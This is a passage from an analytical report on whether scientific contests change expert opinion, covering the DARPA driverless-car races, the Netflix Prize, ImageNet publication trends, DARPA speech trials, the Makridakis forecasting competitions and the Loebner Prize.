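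Equipment spread from the races too. David Hall, who competed in 2005 as half of a two-man team, had built a sensor with 64 spinning lasers, and seven of the 11 finalists used it in 2007. Bojarski and colleagues credit the Urban Challenge with leading to later commercial efforts. Jackel, a co-author, had worked on autonomous driving at DARPA and so had some reason to view the contest favorably, but the contestants' careers support the claim.

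### Possible and near

A person can believe that a machine could drive a car without expecting a driverless service that people can use within a few years. That expectation also depends on cost, law, public trust and how many unusual situations remain to be solved.

The races were much stronger evidence about whether driverless desert driving was feasible than about when driverless taxis would arrive. Five finishers in 2005 would have been almost inconceivable if desert driving had been beyond the technology of the time, so sceptics about feasibility should have changed their minds. But the same result was almost equally likely whether driverless taxis were ten or 30 years away. The speed of improvement was only a weak reason to expect them sooner, because the last few improvements needed to finish the course had made progress look faster than it was.

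In *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a newspaper columnist distinguished between whether computers could drive and whether driverless cars would soon be in use. Ten years earlier, the columnist would have said confidently that computers couldn't drive in a crowded city. Google's car changed the columnist's mind several years after the last race, but the columnist still didn't expect to see such cars on the roads "any time soon".

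Others expected much faster progress. According to The New York Review of Books, Morgan Stanley predicted in 2013 that cars would have "complete autonomous capability" between 2018 and 2022, and that all cars on the market would be autonomous by 2026. A later introduction to *The Day Vehicles Started Driving Themselves* (2004), a reporter's account of the first race, mentions an estimate of up to 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 and calls it optimistic but plausible.

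Both were badly wrong about scale. Far fewer than 10 million cars could drive themselves in 2020, and people still do nearly all the driving at the end of 2026. The armed forces' target for 2015 was also out of reach. In March 2014, DARPA was still describing work to improve unmanned ground vehicles for the Marine Corps.

The forecast of capability was more accurate. Buntz (2025), in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*, reports that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. By June 2025 its cars had driven 96 million miles with passengers but no driver. The Chinese company Baidu had provided more than 11 million rides. These services are driverless but fall short of complete autonomy because they cover only particular cities.

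Some sceptics made the opposite mistake. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018 because he saw "an immense amount of hype", including claims that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear, as he recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*. He was right about the hype, but in January 2024, after authorities had ordered some robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated". Less than two years later, Waymo was giving a quarter of a million rides a week. Brooks's *Five New Technology Predictions for the Next Decade*, which covers the period to 2036, still leaves open whether self-driving cars in the US will be "successful or abandoned". Abandonment now looks unlikely, given the size of the services already running.

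Expectations did overshoot, but it is hard to blame the races for much of it. Morgan Stanley's forecast came six years after the last race, when Google's car had driven half a million miles on public roads. The engineers who had taken part were more careful about what their cars could do. In 2006 Thrun and colleagues wrote that their car, Stanley, could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. Thrun later said that Google's car could manage only about 50,000 miles of freeway without a major mistake, and that releasing it would be too risky. After the 2005 race he had predicted that autonomous vehicles would be "as important as the Internet", but he gave no date.

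A bank's forecast and an unattributed estimate show that some investors and journalists expected too much too soon. Neither is a survey of experts, so they don't show what most roboticists thought.

### What the races left out

Even the Urban Challenge was much simpler than driving in a city. Berger and Rumpe, who had organised one of the finalist teams, point out in *Autonomous Driving* (2014) that it had no pedestrians or cyclists and that vehicles didn't need to recognise traffic lights or signs. DARPA again supplied closely spaced points along the route. Professional drivers in a fleet of Ford Tauruses provided the human traffic, and they drove conservatively. The 2005 race had no moving traffic at all, because officials stopped a slower robot whenever a faster one needed to pass.

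The races also took place in the desert, so they did little to test the vehicles in bad weather. Google's car later had trouble in the rain, when its lasers bounced off shiny surfaces.

A few hours of driving could not have tested rare events in any case. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that failures are at least m miles apart on average takes about 3m miles without a failure. Stanley's 418 miles without a failure were enough to show that it failed less than about once in 140 miles. More than 40,000 people die on US roads each year (Montemerlo 2008), and Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so there is about one death for every 75 million miles. Showing that driverless cars are at least as safe would take about 225 million miles without a death. The 11 finalists in 2007 drove at most 660 miles in total.

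Waymo's 96 million miles were also too few to settle whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but less serious crashes happen more often, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Waymo reports 79% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than its benchmark for human drivers. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on choosing a benchmark that fits the roads where its cars drive.

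Before the 2005 race, Tether said DARPA's job was to "take the technical excuse off the table", so that nobody could go on saying driverless vehicles were impossible. This is a sound answer to complaints that the races left out too much, because a single success on an announced course is enough to refute that claim. Pedestrians or a million miles of testing would have added nothing. DARPA mostly kept to this limited aim at the time, and in its 2006 report it warned Congress that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge".

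The reply doesn't cover everything DARPA has claimed since. In *Grand Challenge*, a page about its history, DARPA credits the races with helping to make fleets of autonomous vehicles "a near certainty for the first quarter of the 21st century". The races could not have supported this claim about timing without the years of road testing that followed.

Tether said the government would not sponsor another robot race after 2007. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, then set their own engineers a similar test. They chose ten 100-mile routes around the Bay Area, and a run didn't count if the person at the wheel steered or touched the brakes. The team took a year and a half to complete all ten routes. The test was harder than DARPA's in most respects, but it had no rival entrants or independent assessor.

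## The Netflix Prize: predicting film ratings, 2006 to 2009

Before its public contest, Netflix held a small internal one. Its engineers compared Cinematch, the program that recommended films to customers, with an alternative, which did slightly better. They were curious about the many other methods in the research literature. But according to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), researchers had tested those methods on at most a few million ratings, and Netflix had about a billion. Trying them all would have taken Netflix's small team a long time, so Reed Hastings, the chief executive, suggested a public contest.

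### The data and the rules

Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films and television series between 1998 and 2005. Each rating was a whole number of stars from 1 to 5, listed with its date. Contestants also got a list of 2,817,131 more recent ratings with the stars removed, and had to predict the stars for all of them.

The score was the root mean squared error:

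RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

Suppose a program predicts five ratings:

| Film | Actual | Predicted | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 5, so their average is 1 and the RMSE is 1 star. Film E accounts for 4 of that 5, so a contestant gains most by avoiding large errors.

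According to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*, predicting that every user would give a film its average rating produced a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 1.0540 stars. Netflix's Cinematch was about 10% better. Netflix offered a million dollars for a further 10% improvement, which meant reducing the typical error by slightly less than a tenth of a star.

Under its rules, Netflix (2006) randomly split the hidden ratings into two halves, a quiz set used for the leaderboard and a test set used to decide the prize. It kept the split and the test scores secret. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set, so the winner needed 0.8572 or less on the test set, equivalent to about 0.8563 on the quiz set. Once a team passed the target on the leaderboard, everyone had 30 days to submit final entries. If two entries tied to four decimal places, the earlier one would win.

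Each year that nobody won the grand prize, Netflix offered a $50,000 progress prize to the best team if it had improved on the previous best result by at least 1%. To receive the money, the team had to give Netflix its code and publish a description detailed enough for other practitioners to reproduce the result. The progress prizes therefore paid leading teams to reveal their methods during the contest, whereas CASP gave groups a reason to keep discoveries secret between rounds.

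### Fast gains, then slow ones

In the rules, Netflix called a 10% improvement "pretty tough" but saw "a good chance it can be achieved", though it might take months or years. Contestants matched Cinematch within a week and were about 5% better within a month. The later scores come from the teams' own accounts, including contestant Joseph Sill's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010).

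| Date | Leader | RMSE on the quiz set | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2006 | Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| 1 October 2007 | BellKor (AT&T Labs) | 0.8712 | 8.43% |
| October 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos | 0.8616 | 9.44% |
| March 2009 | Pragmatic Theory | 0.8597 | 9.64% |
| 26 June 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8558 | 10.05% |
| 26 July 2009 | The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 10.10% |

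The first year produced more than four fifths of the improvement that Netflix wanted, and the rest took another 21 months. BellKor's members thought they had already used most of the clues in the data. Xavier Amatriain, a Netflix engineer, adds another possible reason in *Big & Personal* (Amatriain). People rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurately anyone can predict their ratings, and the prize target was fairly close to that limit. The slowdown was therefore only weak evidence that researchers had run out of ideas.

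### How matrix factorization works

Imagine a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. It has 8.5 billion cells, and the ratings Netflix released fill about 1.2% of them. Matrix factorization predicts the rating that viewer u would give film i as

r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far the film's ratings are above or below that average, and bᵤ is how generous or harsh the viewer is. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) uses the example of a viewer, Joe, rating *Titanic*. If the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average, then the first three terms add up to a predicted rating of 3.9 stars.

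The last term represents taste. The film has a list of numbers, qᵢ, and the viewer has one of the same length, pᵤ. The program multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds the results. If *Titanic* has (1.0, −0.5) and Joe has (0.4, 0.2), this gives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the prediction rises to 4.2.

The program learns these lists from the ratings:

1. Start with small random numbers.
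2. Take a known rating, predict it, and calculate the error e, the actual rating minus the prediction.
3. Adjust both lists slightly: qᵢ becomes qᵢ + γ(e pᵤ − λqᵢ), and pᵤ becomes pᵤ + γ(e qᵢ − λpᵤ).
4. Go through all the ratings repeatedly, until predictions for a separate set of ratings stop improving.

The constant γ sets the size of each step, and λ pulls the numbers towards zero, so that the program doesn't infer strong tastes from a few ratings. If Joe actually gave *Titanic* five stars, the error is 0.8. With γ at 0.1 and λ at zero, the lists become (1.032, −0.484) and (0.48, 0.16), and the prediction rises from 4.2 to about 4.3.

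Some of the program's numbers are easy to interpret, although nobody specifies their meanings in advance. In the Netflix data, one number separated crude comedies and horror films from serious dramas with strong female leads. Another separated quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones.

Earlier systems often filled the table's empty cells with guesses before factorizing it, which was slow and could distort the data. In December 2006 the programmer Brandyn Webb, writing as Simon Funk, explained on his website how to factorize the table using only the known ratings. He had risen suddenly to fourth place on the leaderboard, and other teams soon adopted the method.

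### Blending, and why rivals merged

Blending means combining the predictions of several models, usually as a weighted sum. It works because different models make different mistakes. If two models each have an RMSE of s and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the RMSE of their average is

s √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two models each had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.90 and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging their predictions would give an RMSE of about 0.877. In BellKor's 2007 entry, matrix factorization alone had an RMSE of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network, had an RMSE of 0.8990. A blend of the two had an RMSE of 0.88.

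Even a bad model can improve a blend if it captures a pattern the others don't. Sill's favourite such model used only the day of the week, because people gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays. The Austrian team BigChaos trained its models past the point where each was most accurate on its own, because this made the blend better.

Teams could improve easily by merging, because a rival's models were likely to differ from their own. In the last two days before the 2007 deadline, the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and took second place. Two other rivals then merged and tied with BellKor. BellKor made a last submission and won by 8.43% to 8.38%.

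Teams could merge without sharing their methods, since a partner could send in only predictions. The Grand Prize Team, itself formed by a merger, offered two thirds of the million dollars to newcomers in proportion to how much they improved its score. Sill joined and contributed a method for varying the weights in a blend according to how many ratings a film or customer had. The team's RMSE fell from 0.8626 to 0.8613. Sill calculated that each reduction of 0.0001 was worth almost $7,000.

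After the mergers, the leading entries in 2009 all contained models of every main kind, so first place no longer showed which kind was best. The evidence for comparing them came from the teams' papers, which reported the accuracy of individual models.

Teams also extracted information from the leaderboard. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describe how the winning team set the weights of its final blend. To do this it needed to know how closely each model's predictions, x, followed the hidden ratings, y. With both measured from their averages, this is

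Σ xy = ½ (Σ x² + Σ y² − Σ (y − x)²)

The team could calculate the first sum from its own predictions and the second from the hidden ratings' variance, which contestants knew. It could calculate the third, the squared error, from the model's leaderboard score. The team could therefore fit its blend to the hidden ratings without seeing them.

This was a clever use of the feedback, but it tuned the blend to the quiz set. Töscher and colleagues estimated that fitting about 820 sets of predictions would make the RMSE about 0.0007 lower on the quiz set than on the test set. They shrank the weights towards zero, which reduced the expected bias to about 0.0004. Netflix limited teams to one submission a week, and later one a day, but its rules let one person belong to several teams. When BellKor won in 2007, a team called "KorBell" was second on the leaderboard. The blog post *Netflix* (2007) suggested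 that the daily limit was the reason for the second team.

### The finish

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three earlier teams, passed the target on 26 June 2009. During the final 30 days, the Grand Prize Team joined with another alliance to form The Ensemble, a group of 30 people. They kept their scores off the leaderboard until the last day, fearing that their rivals would respond by recruiting more help.

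The Ensemble took the lead on 25 July with 0.8554. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos matched this score the next day, 20 minutes before the contest closed. The Ensemble then submitted an entry that scored 0.8553, which put it first on the public leaderboard. But both teams had an RMSE of 0.8567 on the test set, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

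Both scores were slightly worse on the test set than on the quiz set. Cinematch also scored about 0.001 worse on the test set, so most of the difference was to be expected. The rest is close to the winning team's estimate of its own overfitting. The hidden test scores therefore confirmed that the 10% improvement was real, but could not separate the two best entries.

### What specialists came to believe

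Koren and Bell wrote in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that neighbourhood methods, which predict a rating from similar films or viewers, "used to dominate the field". In August 2009 Koren and his co-authors wrote that the contest had shown matrix factorization to be superior. A month later, Töscher and colleagues wrote that simple factor models could "easily" beat neighbourhood methods in speed and accuracy.

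These were the winners, and Koren had helped develop the methods he praised. But Sill, from the rival team, also called matrix factorization the leading technique. The change seems to have happened quickly. By the first progress prize, less than a year after Funk's post, matrix factorization was already the best single model in BellKor's blend.

The gap between neighbourhood methods and matrix factorization was smaller than the winners implied. An improved neighbourhood method reached an RMSE of 0.9086 by itself, compared with 0.8914 for matrix factorization in BellKor's 2007 entry. Both were far better than Cinematch, so the contest improved neighbourhood methods too. These methods also remained useful in blends, because they pick up strong links between a few films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, that factor models tend to miss.

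A single well-designed model could evidently achieve much of what a blend gained. Pragmatic Theory later built one with an RMSE of 0.8713, almost exactly that of BellKor's 2007 blend of 107 models. This qualifies Sill's view that the power of blending was the contest's main lesson. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* recounts later re-runs in which well-tuned older methods matched many newer ones.

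The contest mainly changed beliefs about which methods to use. There is less evidence that it changed beliefs about feasibility. Hastings, who had tried and failed to improve the predictions himself over a Christmas holiday, told Fortune (*Box office boffo for brainiacs*, 2009) that the field's "enormous progress" was one of his biggest surprises. But he was not a specialist, and Netflix had said at the start that a 10% improvement was probably achievable.

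### What Netflix used

*Netflix Recommendations* (Amatriain and Basilico, 2012) reports that Netflix put into service two algorithms from the first progress prize, matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine. Its engineers first had to make them work with more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and keep up as customers added more. Both were still in use in 2012. The common account that Netflix spent a million dollars on a system it never used is true only of the final blend.

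The blend of these two was about 7.5% more accurate than Cinematch, so for a $50,000 prize Netflix got roughly three quarters of the improvement it wanted. Its engineers also tested some of the new methods from the 2009 entry, but judged the gain too small to justify the work.

### Accurate ratings and useful recommendations

Netflix scored entries by rating error because it was easy to measure, but the company needed to recommend films people would enjoy. A program can predict ratings more accurately and still recommend worse films. If a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars, a program that predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 1 has an RMSE of 0.45, but it recommends the second-best film. Another that predicts 4, 3 and 2 has an RMSE of 1, but it recommends the best one.

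This happens with real data too. *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (2010) compared leading algorithms by how well they chose a short list of titles. Improvements in RMSE often didn't lead to better lists, and listing popular titles regardless of the viewer's tastes could beat some common methods.

Streaming widened the gap between the contest's task and the company's. A customer ordering a DVD chose carefully because exchanging it took more than a day, while someone streaming could sample several films in an evening. Amatriain describes a simple ranking formula that uses a weighted sum of a film's popularity and its predicted rating. Netflix then tried many other kinds of information, some of which greatly improved its rankings, and predicted ratings became one input among many. Netflix later replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, as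 it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

Researchers were slower to change their measure. Amatriain, Castells and colleagues (2012), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation*, observed that error in predicted ratings was still "by far the dominant" way to test recommendation methods offline, although most of the field seemed to agree that it was not enough. Rating error was already the traditional measure in 2006, so the contest was not solely responsible. But the contest gave researchers a large dataset and a well-known set of scores to beat, both built around that measure.

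### The privacy affair

Netflix had replaced customers' names with random numbers and altered some of the ratings and dates. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed, in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, that customers could still be identified. Few customers had rated the same combination of films, so an attacker who knew a little about a customer could pick out that person's record. Their program compared what the attacker knew with every record, gave more weight to obscure films, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second-best.

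They calculated that eight ratings would identify 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They then compared the data with public reviews by only a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and found two very strong matches. A match could expose ratings that a person had never made public, including ones that hinted at their politics.

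Customers sued Netflix in December 2009. One of them, a lesbian mother who had not come out, feared that the data could reveal her sexuality. Netflix had already announced a second contest, which would have included customers' ages, genders and postcodes. It cancelled the second contest in March 2010, after settling the lawsuit and discussing the matter with the US Federal Trade Commission.

Open access to the data had made the contest attractive. Netflix had chosen a dataset that would just fit in a typical laptop's memory, so almost anyone could compete, but it could not recall the copies once thousands of teams had them.

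### Were the people and the methods worth more than the winning model?

Bell and colleagues had a good reply to the complaint that Netflix didn't use the winning system. They argued that the contest had also given researchers far better data and drawn talented people into the field. They weren't independent, since all of them had competed except Bennett, who had worked on the contest for Netflix. But an executive at the internet radio company Pandora also said that the company had built some of the contest's ideas into its own system.

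The requirement to publish helped newcomers catch up. Sill started almost two years late and learned the main techniques from BellKor's paper. He thought The Ensemble's entry took more original work from its rivals than theirs took from The Ensemble, because BellKor had been required to publish.

Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, used the contest in his machine learning course. He graded each student on how much their algorithm improved the class's blended predictions, which rewarded students for trying unusual approaches. The first class achieved an improvement of about 6%. When he taught the course again after the contest ended, one team took a week to make gains that had taken the original contestants months.

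The claim that the prize drew people into the field is harder to judge, because some of them would have entered it anyway and others didn't stay. The two members of Pragmatic Theory had no formal training in machine learning and competed in their spare time. At the press conference announcing their victory, Sill asked whether they would quit their jobs and become researchers. One of them, Martin Piotte, shrugged and said he might take up another hobby.

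## Publication counts and comparison cases: was the contest the cause?

The history of a single contest can show who changed their mind and when, but not what would have happened without it. Counting papers before and after a result, or comparing fields that had a contest with fields that didn't, can help answer that question. Most counts so far cover neural networks and the ImageNet result of 2012.

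### Papers on each method, 1993 to 2018

Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces which methods AI researchers worked on by searching 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences for keywords belonging to five approaches. It uses a statistical program, LiteRate, to estimate how fast papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed by more than chance would explain.

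Before 2013, different approaches became popular at different times. Support vector machines did so in the mid-1990s, for example, and a family of Bayesian models in the 2000s. In 2013 the number of neural network papers published per year rose sharply, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level. An approach whose yearly output stays level loses share as the field grows. If 100 papers a year use a method while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000, the method's share falls from 10% to 2%.

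The date fits the view that ImageNet caused the change. If the rise had begun in 2009, the contest could not have started it. But other things happened at about the same time. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011, and in 2013 its researchers showed that networks could learn useful relationships between words from unlabelled text. Conference papers also take months to write and review, so work on some of the 2013 papers probably began before the ImageNet result. Once "deep learning" was fashionable, researchers also had a reason to put the phrase in the abstracts of work they would have done anyway.

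Separate counts for each kind of conference would help show whether ImageNet or cheaper hardware started the rise in neural network papers. If ImageNet did, the papers should have increased first at the vision conferences, rather than everywhere at about the same time, as they should have if the cause was cheaper hardware. Koch and Peterson's estimates combine all 14 conferences, including ones on vision, language and web search, so they don't show which happened.

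Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. They measured how closely each person's new papers resembled their old ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before 2013, this similarity had no clear relation to how often other researchers cited the new papers. From 2013, ten extra points of similarity were associated with a citation ranking about two percentile points lower. However, researchers who stuck to their old subjects published more papers. The researchers who had been most successful before 2013 changed subjects more slowly than others.

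So researchers had a fairly weak reason to switch, and many of the most established were slow to do so. This fits the vision researcher Jitendra Malik's recollection that sceptics took a year or two to be persuaded. Bao and colleagues chose 2013 as their dividing line because they assumed AlexNet had started the shift, so their results are not separate evidence that the contest caused it.

### How big a jump was AlexNet?

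If AlexNet had been far ahead of its time, its score should stand out from the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years of progress at the previous rate. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet had 16.4% without extra training data, a further improvement of 9.4 points, so the jump was

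9.4 / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

The 1 is the year of progress that would have happened anyway. But error rates rarely fall in a straight line, since going from 2% to 1% is usually harder than going from 50% to 49%. The jump was worth four years when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six when measured by 1 divided by the error rate. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet didn't qualify on any of the three measures.

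The analysis is weak because the earlier trend consists of only two points. The first calculation would give a jump of 1.5 years if the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point lower, and 6.4 years if it had been one point higher. The organisers also changed about a third of the categories between 2010 and 2011, so the two points come from different tests. In 2012 the best system with hand-designed features had an error of 26.2%, no better than the year before, and at that rate of progress such systems would never have reached AlexNet's score. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that AlexNet was decades ahead, but it provides little evidence about whether the jump was worth two years or ten.

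Even a jump of three years could reasonably have changed many minds, because most vision researchers were deciding which method to spend the next few years on, not forecasting error rates. AlexNet's ten-point lead was strong evidence about which to choose. AlexNet also gave them a reason to expect further gains, since it had done well largely by being bigger than earlier networks and learning from more pictures, and networks and training sets could both keep growing.

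Beliefs may also have lagged behind the evidence. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) describes "gradual progress followed by explosion" as typical of computing and gives deep learning as an example. If researchers ignore years of small successes, one more ordinary success can make them catch up all at once. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks it took a striking result on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. He says acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. This is one person's guess, made 11 years later, but it agrees with Malik's recollection.

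### Speech recognition, 1987 and 1988

DARPA had used contests to settle a dispute about methods 25 years earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for "extracting gold from the sea", and funding largely dried up. Most researchers who remained thought a computer would need rules about grammar and the sounds of speech. The main alternative was the hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each word is to produce each sequence of sounds. To recognise a sentence, it looks for the words that maximise

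P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The first term measures how well the words fit the recording, and the second measures how likely people are to say them. According to John Makhoul, who helped build such models at the company BBN, linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA's Charles Wayne organised a competition in 1987 between BBN's statistical system and a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon. BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won easily.

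The first result looks less convincing in the official record. According to LDC, an archive of speech and language data, BBN reported its results in March 1987 on 100 sentences from four speakers. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on 100 different sentences from ten speakers. BBN's system was also "speaker-dependent", meaning it had learned each speaker's voice beforehand. A narrow win under those conditions is almost no evidence of which method was better.

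The organisers had fixed much of this by June 1988. For systems meant to work with any voice, LDC lists a standard training set of 2,880 sentences from 72 speakers, none of whom appeared in the test. A standard grammar also limited the word sequences a system had to consider. Such details mattered a great deal. In *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988), BBN reported getting only 1.4% of words wrong, but it used one of three artificial grammars and 28 minutes of training speech from each speaker.

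By the early 1990s the best speech recognition systems were statistical, so the dispute had ended within a few years. But the contest was not the only reason. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had been working on statistical recognition since the 1970s. At Carnegie Mellon, Reddy's doctoral student Kai-Fu Lee had built a statistical system called SPHINX, and the organisers of the June 1988 tests adopted some conventions from his dissertation. Lee had probably started before BBN's narrow win, so part of the losing side was already changing its mind.

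DARPA was also paying for the research, which makes the adoption hard to interpret. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, writes that no other sort of programme "could have been funded at the time", at least in America. A researcher who still believed in hand-written rules had to compete on word accuracy or find another sponsor. One such researcher complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again". Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA's authority and resources, as well as its tests, with helping to move AI from rules to machine learning.

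### The Makridakis forecasting competitions

In business forecasting, successive contests supported one conclusion for 20 years and then a different one. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series of past figures, such as monthly sales. Simple methods did at least as well as the elaborate statistical models that academics recommended. One was exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. When the pair presented their results to the Royal Statistical Society in London, some statisticians there blamed the results on the pair's lack of skill with the complicated models.

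That was a fair objection, and Makridakis answered it with a contest. He invited experts to apply their favourite methods to 1,001 series, and published the results in 1982. The simple methods again did well. In the third competition, published in 2000 and covering 3,003 series, a new technique called the Theta method performed best. Other statisticians soon showed that it was essentially exponential smoothing with a trend added.

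Practical forecasters took these results seriously, but many theoretical statisticians did not, and Makridakis and Hibon were still complaining about this in 2000. The contest had removed the objection about skill, but a theorist could still argue that a good model should explain the data as well as predict it.

In the fourth competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, all six entries that relied on machine learning alone lost to a simple average of three smoothing methods. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than that average. Two years later, the leading teams in a contest to forecast Walmart sales relied on machine learning. The winner used large collections of decision trees and beat the best simple method by about 22%, though more than 90% of the roughly 5,500 teams failed to beat that method.

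The task had changed by the later rounds, so their results don't show that the earlier ones were wrong. Most series in the early rounds were short and unrelated, so a complicated model had little to learn from. Walmart supplied about 42,000 related series with prices and a calendar of events, and a model could apply what it learned from one product to another. Forecasters were right to conclude that simple methods were best for short, separate series, but some went beyond the evidence and concluded that simple methods were best in general.

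### A contest that moved few experts, and a change without a contest

The Loebner Prize had nearly everything a scheduled contest needs. Every year from 1991 to 2019, judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people without knowing which was which, and the most humanlike program won a prize. In the first year, five of the ten judges mistook the winning program for a person.

AI researchers were mostly unimpressed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called the Loebner Prize an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could persuade its sponsor, Hugh Loebner, to end it. The winning programs relied on stock phrases, jokes and changes of subject, which experts could see had little to do with understanding language. Because they thought the contest almost certainly did not measure progress toward that goal, its scores gave them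 no reason to change their minds.

Large language models changed expert opinion far more, without a scheduled contest. Researchers scored the models on standing benchmarks such as GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018 with some of the answers hidden. They could also try the models on their own questions, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they had less need for an independent assessor. DeepMind did not let outside researchers try AlphaFold2 in 2020, which is partly why CASP's blind test mattered so much.

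Ambitious goals without a good measure seem to achieve less. In 2003 a conference of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments, set four challenges for computer security. One was to eliminate, within a decade, attacks that shut down websites by flooding them with traffic. Regli and colleagues cite a review from 20 years later that found nobody had met the challenges, partly because some of their goals were subjective.

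### Shared code, cheap computing and industry money

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho argues that people give too much credit for recent progress to neural networks, and also to contests alone. He attributes the speed of modern machine learning to the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges, and thinks a field with only two of these moves noticeably more slowly. With all three, a researcher can rerun someone else's experiment within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score improves.

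His account is about progress, but it also suggests how beliefs might change. Sceptics who can run the code don't have to trust anyone. The cases allow a rough comparison:

| Case | Shared data? | Shared code? | Change in expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech trials, 1987–88 | Yes | Teams had to share methods | Large, over a few years |
| DARPA desert race, 2005 | No | Not required | Some veterans surprised that it was possible so soon |
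| Netflix Prize, 2006–09 | Yes | With Netflix only, but winners published their methods | New preferred method within about a year |
| ImageNet, 2012 | Yes | Widely available by 2013 | Large, within a year or two |
| CASP, 2020 | Yes | Not at the time | Large, within days |
| Loebner Prize, 1991–2019 | No | Not required | Very small |
| Large language models | Partly | Partly | Large, with no scheduled contest |

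CASP's 2020 result is the clearest evidence that experts can change their minds without seeing any code. Code probably matters more later, when other groups want to use a method. Even then, the Netflix Prize is a partial exception to Donoho's rule. He lists it as a contest without shared code, but contestants achieved most of the improvement within a year because they described their ideas publicly.

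The cases in this report are famous, so they are not a representative sample of scientific contests. By Donoho's count, researchers have held thousands of challenges, but few have a reputation for changing a field. Anyone who studies only the well-known ones will overestimate how often contests change beliefs.

Donoho also suggests that neural networks succeeded partly through luck. He points to later research on a different kind of image classifier, which is easier to explain and needs less computing power, and says it could have matched AlexNet's gain in 2012. If someone had entered it, the money and talent might have gone there instead. He adds that earlier contests drove large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and voices without deep learning. Koch and Peterson disagree, arguing that other methods could not make the same use of graphics processors and large datasets. Their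 position seems stronger, because the earlier contests show that many methods improve when people compete, but not that any of them would have kept improving for as long as neural networks have.

Cheaper computing is the most serious rival explanation. By 2009 Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had shown that graphics processors greatly sped up the training of neural networks. To separate the effect of a contest from that of hardware, one would ideally calculate

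effect of contest = change in a field with the contest − change in a similar field without it

Hardware became cheaper for fields with and without a contest, so comparing the two should cancel out its effect. But it is hard to find a second field that the contest didn't affect. Language researchers, for example, had no ImageNet, but they also heard about AlexNet's win there.

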